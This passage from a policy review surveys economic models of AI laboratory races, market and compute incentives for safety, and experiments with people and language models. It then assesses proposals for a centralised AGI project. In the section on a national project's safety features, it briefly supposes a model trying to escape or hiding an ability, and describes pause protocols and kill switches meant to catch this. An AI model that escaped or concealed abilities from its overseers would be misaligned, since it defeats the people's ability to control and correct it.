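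In this model, a laboratory hurries because it prefers its profits sooner, bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and wants the prize for finishing first. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the three laboratories instead chose one common research share to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. These figures follow from one scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

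The desire to win the prize explains most of the hurry. At the racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A laboratory influenced only by impatience and the shared danger would refuse that delay only if the reduction were less than 0.0075, so the desire to win has to account for the rest. Removing the contest before the shared danger closes over 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. Removing it after the shared danger closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

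Part of this result follows from Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories spend half their compute on research. The prize therefore accounts for whatever part of that share the other motives don't explain. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest of any strength makes the laboratories choose that share.

The coordinated pace is also extreme. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means spending about 0.06% of compute on capability research instead of 50%. The laboratories would still finish because their total compute doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over that time. In reality, investors might not pay for that growth if the laboratories had almost stopped improving their models.

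One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all laboratories, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. This supports Anthropic's reluctance to pause alone, though it does not mean a pause is useless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a credible commitment by one firm because they expect its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the competitors' response depends on how the prize works, and that they may not slow down.

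Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. Better safety work can reduce the risk, but each laboratory would still gain just as much from hurrying. Even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times as much as in the scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

If laboratories published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, but they do not publish every discovery immediately. A laboratory has usually had months to use a finished model privately before releasing it, and it can keep its training methods secret. A rival may also still release a better model.

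### When two firms can pause

The laboratories in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without government intervention.

Each firm's profit at any moment is e^(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g*, faster than a paused firm advances but slower than a firm at full speed. The firms face no risk while both stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster,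 which may increase with how far above it that firm is. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium the researchers find among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. If it is high, the firms race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are possible, so two firms in the same position could race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. A public agreement could help them settle on holding back.

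The researchers sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if this number is at least

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose profits would grow 4% a year if both firms raced and 2% if both kept to the threshold. Racing together then pays better only if the effective hazard is below 2% a year. Even above that level, each firm may be tempted to pull ahead of a rival that is holding back. The formula also assumes that firms discount future profits faster than those profits grow. That assumption fits a company growing as fast as Anthropic poorly, although no company can grow like that for long.

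Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Government funding for alignment research, which Arrow's argument supports, would therefore make pacing easier but not guarantee it.

In this model, the threshold rises whatever the firms do, so they get safety progress without funding it. If real firms must fund safety research, each may leave it to the other, and a pause would bring less safety progress. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. A firm that also cared about harm to everyone else would be more willing to pause.

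Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness helps, unlike in the 2013 model, because firms that can see each other can respond quickly when one breaks a promise. Outside evaluators working inside laboratories could shorten the delay if they were allowed to tell rivals what they saw, as well as the company and the public.

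### Safety that customers pay for

The race models treat safety as something that slows a developer down. But preventing many everyday faults also makes a product easier to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this case, with one provider supplying an AI model to several competing businesses. Travel agencies, for example, might use it as a chatbot and lose customers when it gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

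The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. The businesses then negotiate their fees, pay for extra safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. A business's cost for each unit it produces is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its version of the model and *b* measures how expensive its remaining mistakes are. The exponent *β* says how quickly training reduces them. More safety data lowers the business's costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors.

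Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The AI provider also has a reason to spend on safety, even though customers don't blame it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may spend too little, since it has to share the benefit. If a round of safety training costs $60 million and adds $100 million, before that cost, to the combined profits of the provider and its customers, a provider that can bargain for only half of the gain would skip the training, because it would collect only $50 million.

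A legal minimum for safety raises spending in this model, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. If the minimum is very strict, though, lower profits may slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

This is good evidence that markets can pay for some kinds of safety. It supports Anthropic's claim that safety and commercial success can go together, at least for reliable advice and polite chatbots. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Accidents affect the businesses through lost reputation or fines, so harm to strangers, by far the largest loss in the $1 billion test example, counts only if it leads to one of these.

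Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful and that launching first brings no advantage. Those assumptions fit a new frontier model less well than a mature product that a company can improve gradually.

### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

Governments can raise the price of compute through taxes or export controls, or lower it through subsidies such as China's compute vouchers. Jensen and colleagues ask what a price change does to safety. In their model a laboratory buys compute and uses *X* units to improve performance, *p*, and *Y* units to improve safety, *s*:

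*p* = *BX*^*β*

*s* = *AY*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

The exponents *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it gets more capable. A laboratory's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all laboratories, and *s* is its odds of avoiding a disaster. An *s* of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding disaster.

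When the laboratories are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A laboratory that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold for *θ* is 1. If *θ* is 2, doubling the compute cuts the odds from 4 to about 2.8, and the chance of safety falls from 80% to 74%. Making compute more expensive would then improve safety. If *θ* is 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance from 80% to nearly 83%, and more expensive compute would reduce safety by leaving less compute for safety work.

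Nobody knows the value of *θ* for frontier models. Researchers have measured how performance improves with compute across many tasks, but there is much less evidence about safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on the number of firms, though in their model it always brings AGI closer.

A small subsidy to one laboratory can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one can make it almost perfectly safe, because the favoured laboratory no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a laboratory that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more careful often reduces safety. Helping a weaker laboratory catch up is also risky if safety gets much harder as performance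 improves. South Korea lends similar numbers of chips to closely matched teams, which in this model could encourage them to cut corners on safety. The government would still have good reasons to do this, such as fairness and learning which team is best.

The large subsidy works only because each laboratory in the model suffers a loss when a disaster occurs. A soft budget constraint would weaken the incentive this creates to spend the cheap compute on safety.

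### Taking compute from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways a regulator could increase safety research: taking compute from paying customers or taking it from capability research. It starts with one laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

Taking compute from customers makes their service slower or more limited, but new models arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time. It also affects customers later, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when the research finishes.

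Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, they would lose a lot from a delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they would receive less, some should come from capability research. For example, chips designed for training might be poorly suited to serving customers, who would then gain less from an early finish.

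In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when customers give up services worth about two months of normal use for extra safety work. Most of that work comes early, when its results can protect every later AI model. Slowing capability research as well would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point. The coordinated pace in the racing paper reduces it to about 4%, but allows a delay of more than four years, while the regulator in this model may not delay any capability by more than 12 months.

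The answer could differ at real laboratories. According to Gan, at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, once capability research uses about 64% of compute, customers lose less if safety compute comes from that research than if it comes from their share, even if they could use all the compute the research frees. At such a laboratory, a rule that took safety compute from customers would take more from them than necessary.

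The calculation also includes competition only as a limit on delay. A laboratory that sells less has less money for its next chips, and one that does less research may fall behind, so neither cut is attractive to a company acting alone. The regulator would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult when the same experiment can serve both.

### People in a small AI race

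All these models assume that developers calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or each company won 50 if they tied.

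A winner who had chosen Unsafe could still lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if neither player ever switched.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
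|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, players did far better when both chose Safe. But a player who expected the other to always choose Unsafe earned slightly more by doing the same than by always choosing Safe, even at the 90% risk.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and neither came true. People did not choose Unsafe noticeably less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

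The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included players' first choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it did not. It also disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more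 likely. The evidence would be much more convincing if a new experiment found the effect after researchers had predicted it.

The game also differs from an AI race in that only the winner, or players who tied for first place, could suffer a setback. A player who finished just behind a reckless opponent kept everything earned along the way, whereas a real catastrophe could also harm the losers and the public. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if they bore only a small part of the harm. The participants, 44% of them South African, were also not executives with billions of dollars and their reputations at stake.

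### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and extended it to groups of three to five. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check of their experiment.

The researchers first tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the score and the likely payoffs. Some models could repeat the rules but made mistakes when they had to track the race or work out an expected payoff. Giving models the correct arithmetic could change what they chose later. Changing only the answer format, such as the code letter for "Unsafe", could also change their choices, though it would probably not make a person more reckless.

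The models used different strategies, and even two that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's last move and to being behind. As the paper's title indicates, the human players' behaviour was more varied, while the models tended towards extreme policies. Researchers therefore cannot simply use language models in place of people to learn how people would behave in a race, though models are cheap enough to help find faults in an experiment before people take part.

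Adding competitors had no consistent effect either, but the payoffs changed with the number of competitors, so the larger races did not isolate its effect. When every company chose Safe, each earned 1 unit per round in a two-player race but lost 0.2 units in a five-player race. Pham and colleagues caution that a language model's choice of Unsafe in this game does not measure how safe it is in ordinary use.

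## Proposals for a single state-run AI project

Some proposals go beyond public shareholdings and would put all frontier development into one government-controlled project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Others, such as Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), want public control because they think oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology.

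### One government, several allies or an international laboratory

The table compares a national project with two that would include other countries. The United States would lead all three.

| | National project | Allied public-private partnership | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | American public money | Allied governments, technology companies and large investors | Member governments and companies buy shares |
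| Control | The US government | The US government, after consulting its allies | The US has 52% of the votes, but major decisions need wider support |
| Existing companies | Work under government contracts and may lose the chips for their own frontier models | Join as partners and keep some of the profits | Develop the models under contract and train no frontier models of their own |
| Access to results | The US government decides | Users in member countries, online or through licensed companies | Members, plus limited cheap access for countries that stop training frontier models |

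A national project would not have to buy the companies, which would cost nearly $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI alone at the valuations given earlier. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can instead make firms accept defence contracts and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the government could use these powers to claim most of the advanced chips, which would end frontier training elsewhere. Lawyers disagree about whether it could do so without Congress or the courts.

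In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of allied governments. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the costs and private contractors do much of the work. The governments would order the next generation of chips, train one frontier model as a pilot and then decide whether to pay for a larger one. If the pilot went well, chip companies would later sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to it. Other developers could still build smaller models.

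*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes an international laboratory modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

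The United States could make most decisions alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or changing the values it is trained to follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If votes matched these percentages exactly, all nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass such a decision, and any four could block it. To stop the United States from taking over the laboratory, half the data centres would be abroad, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

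Intelsat shows that governments can jointly build a valuable technology, but it lost its early dominance. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. New competitors would do more damage to the AI laboratory's purpose, because it needs a monopoly to slow down safely.

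### How Belfield ranks the alternatives

Belfield ranks private companies, a national project and an allied project on seven properties. In the table, 1 is best.

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
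| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies rank last on safety because they compete for customers and do not pay for all the harm they cause. A national project ranks first on security because a government can impose strict vetting. It ranks last on peace because other countries may expect the United States to use the technology against them.

These are one researcher's judgements, and they do not show how large the differences are. Fewer points are better. If every property counts equally, the allied project gets 10 points, while the national project and private companies get 16 each. Avoiding a race and keeping the peace overlap a lot, and counting them as one property would put the national project ahead of private companies, by 13 points to 14. The table therefore supports including allies much more clearly than it supports replacing companies with a national project.

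The allied project's advantage depends on allies being able to restrain the United States. Belfield expects the US government to consult them but make the final decisions. Allies could object by withdrawing their money, researchers or chip-making equipment, but this threat would be much less effective once the United States had a working AGI. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are meant to prevent a repeat, but engineers would have to make them work.

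### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to reduce the danger if the government centralises AI, without taking a position on whether it should. She held semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and looked for precedents in nuclear regulation, intelligence and industry.

| Feature | How it would work | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Researchers report regularly, after each set increase in computing power, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability | CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence |
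| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people | Toyota's cord for stopping a production line |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts, with powers granted by Congress, approve larger training runs and new uses of models | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
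| Geopolitics division | Analysts who work apart from the developers follow foreign progress and plan for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | A joint American-Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment programme |

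In its first year, the CRITIC reporting system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the proposed AI project, a researcher who saw a model trying to escape could stop its training through a designated colleague, but would have to justify the pause within about an hour. The board would decide whether training could resume. The president could also order a halt.

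The board would also vote at fixed points, such as before training and before staff use a new model for research. Each time, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers may be unable to make a convincing case for models much more capable than today's. If they can't, a project that followed her rules would have to stop, perhaps for a long time, even if the government had started it to beat China.

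The precedents give more reason to think the procedures can work than to think people will know when to use them. A Toyota worker can often see a faulty part, but a researcher may not notice that an AI model is hiding an ability. Checking would also become harder if automated researchers sped up development, since a 30-fold increase in speed might require people to spend 30 times as many hours checking the work. The board would also oversee its own government's most important project, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors that other organisations own. The seven features include a plan for responding to an attempted coup by insiders, but Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to solve.

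### Fewer rivals, or one point of failure

Each additional laboratory adds to the chance of a catastrophe. If five laboratories each have a 5% chance of causing one, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. Real laboratories use similar methods and could make the same mistake, which lowers the combined risk and weakens the case for merging them.

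A single project could also choose one set of limits and keep to them without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. It could put several teams on different approaches to alignment and give them more time. But competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that rival laboratories examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might also slow a domestic race without abolishing the competitors.

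Better security is another argument for centralising. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which only levels 4 and 5 protect against determined states. In 2024, no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government could require background checks, windowless secure rooms and a ban on personal phones. Some researchers would probably leave, and the rest would work more slowly.

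The government could impose the same security rules on several companies as on a single project. A single project would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with more resources. One successful theft could give them the best American model. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but cannot tell whether this would outweigh the stronger attacks.

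Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several laboratories, experts at one can expose misconduct at another, and each company has to sell good models to keep its customers. A single project could keep its best model for itself. A few insiders might secretly train that model to obey them, and fewer independent experts would be able to find out. The government could promise to sell access and accept outside checks, but it could break these promises more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

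Secrecy would make such abuses harder to detect and could lead to honest mistakes. According to Belfield, American officials during the Cold War wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, partly because few people could check the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the analysts who track China from the developers because developers could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

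In 2024, Forethought concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but was very uncertain. Its researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher could accept more concentrated power in return for more safety work. The researchers said they might also change their minds if there were a robust way to prevent coups, or evidence that only a centralised project could be secure. Forethought's 2026 proposal was more favourable to an international laboratory, partly because such a laboratory would limit the power of any one country.

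### Why the race with China would continue

Merging the American laboratories would leave the Chinese ones in place. The merger would reduce the field from four American competitors and one Chinese competitor to one from each country, and two competitors are enough to create most of the danger in the simple race described earlier.

A larger lead could still help, because the American project would have time to pause before China caught up. Suppose American laboratories are 24 months from AGI and Chinese laboratories are 32 months away, which gives the United States an eight-month lead. If combining American chips cut the remaining time by a quarter, the United States would need 18 months and its lead would grow to 14. But if China then merged its laboratories and cut its time by the same fraction, it would need 24 months, and the American lead would shrink to six months, less than before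 the mergers. Both countries would also have less time for safety research.

China might speed up by less than this because it lacks advanced chips. But bureaucracy might slow the American project, and Forethought warns that China could respond with more espionage or a blockade of Taiwan. A government that had promised voters victory would also find it harder to pause.

Adding allies could make the project less frightening to China, since a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, but China would still have a reason to compete. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would encourage China to join the laboratory it proposes, but not as a founder.

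*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreigners, including rivals, buy shares in American AI companies instead of creating a national project. A national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, and give rival states stronger reasons to build their own AGI. Shareholders in other countries would at least gain something if an American company succeeded. Bostrom accepts that foreign share ownership would not persuade rivals to abandon their projects today. It also favours people with money to invest. But it requires fewer new institutions than an international laboratory, which could take years to negotiate.

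None of these arrangements would end the international race without an agreement that both countries could check. The verification project is therefore one of Hastings-Woodhouse's most useful ideas, and a government could start it without centralising anything else.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan has already tried a large state project in AI, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982. The project was meant to produce computers that could reason, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. The ministry set up a central institute with researchers on loan from Japanese computer companies. The government spent about 54 billion yen, or over $400 million, over ten years.

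The project committed to one technical approach, in which researchers would write knowledge as logical rules and build special computers with many processors to draw conclusions from them. They aimed for 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. By 1992 they had built a new programming language, an operating system, and working prototypes of the computers, the fastest of which reached the lower end of that range.

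Few customers wanted the machines. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and slow logical inference turned out not to be the main obstacle to getting computers to understand language. The ministry gave the software away. The project trained many researchers and advanced parallel computing, but it did not produce the promised thinking machines. Most of today's frontier models are neural networks, which were outside the project's main plan.

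Private investors made similar mistakes. American companies that sold special computers for rule-based AI collapsed in the late 1980s. But other firms and universities were free to try different methods, and so were Japanese companies outside the project. A modern project that took all the advanced chips would remove that freedom. If it chose the wrong approach to alignment, others might lack the computing power to show that a different one worked.

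Japan's Fifth Generation project also alarmed foreign governments. The United States and Britain both started large computing programmes in 1983, partly in response. A secret American AGI project could easily provoke a stronger reaction, since Japan published its results and was not building a weapon.

### American nuclear plants after deregulation

American nuclear power offers evidence about whether competition makes companies careless. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that generally covered their approved costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they kept more of any savings and bore more of any losses.

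Some policymakers feared that nuclear companies pursuing profit would neglect safety, while others expected them to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns (Hausman, 2011, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*). At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million in sales for each day it is shut down.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a difference-in-differences method to compare several measures of safety before and after the sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents fell from 2.0 to 1.2 a year at the reactors that were sold and from 2.0 to 1.6 at the others. The sold reactors improved by 0.8 and the others by 0.4, so the method would attribute the extra 0.4 to the sales and the change in pricing. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

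Hausman found that safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity after the sales and the end of price regulation. Her summary for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

Most of the utilities that sold reactors were also private companies, so the study does not compare state with private ownership. The same federal regulator licensed and inspected the reactors before and after the sales, so the result is evidence that firms exposed to market prices can run dangerous equipment safely under a strict regulator, but not that they would do so without one. Some of the improvement may also have come from consolidation, since a company that runs many reactors can learn from all of them. That would slightly favour merging laboratories.

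Ordinary incidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophes. A reactor owner loses money soon after many kinds of fault, but an AI company could profit for months from a model with a hidden danger. The AI case would be closer to the nuclear one if a regulator could shut down the company's model whenever it found a serious fault.

### When one project would be safer

A single project would be safer than competing firms only if it reduced racing at home more than it provoked racing abroad. China would have to join an agreement, or be so far behind that it could not catch up during a long pause. The project's security would also have to improve more than attackers' efforts increased.

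The government would then have to use the extra time for safety. A law passed before the project began could give the board power to stop training, protect its members from dismissal for using that power, and require the president to accept its decision. Without such a law, a larger lead might only help the government reach a dangerous capability sooner. Forethought's international laboratory would face this problem early, because it would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

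The project would also need outsiders who could understand its work and stop its leaders from abusing the project. Congress and the courts could do part of this, but they would need independent experts with access to the models. Allies would need powers they could still use after AGI existed. Inside the project, separate teams would have to test different approaches to alignment, and each would need enough computing power to prove the others wrong.

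Finally, the project would have to be safer than well-regulated companies, not just companies racing without rules. Forethought suggests two arrangements between a single state project and private development. A central project could train and test the largest models, then let private companies adapt them and sell access. Or several companies could keep developing models but need a public body's approval before training a much more capable one. The approval system would keep competing sources of expertise and could begin with existing laboratories, so a government that wanted more safety could try it first.
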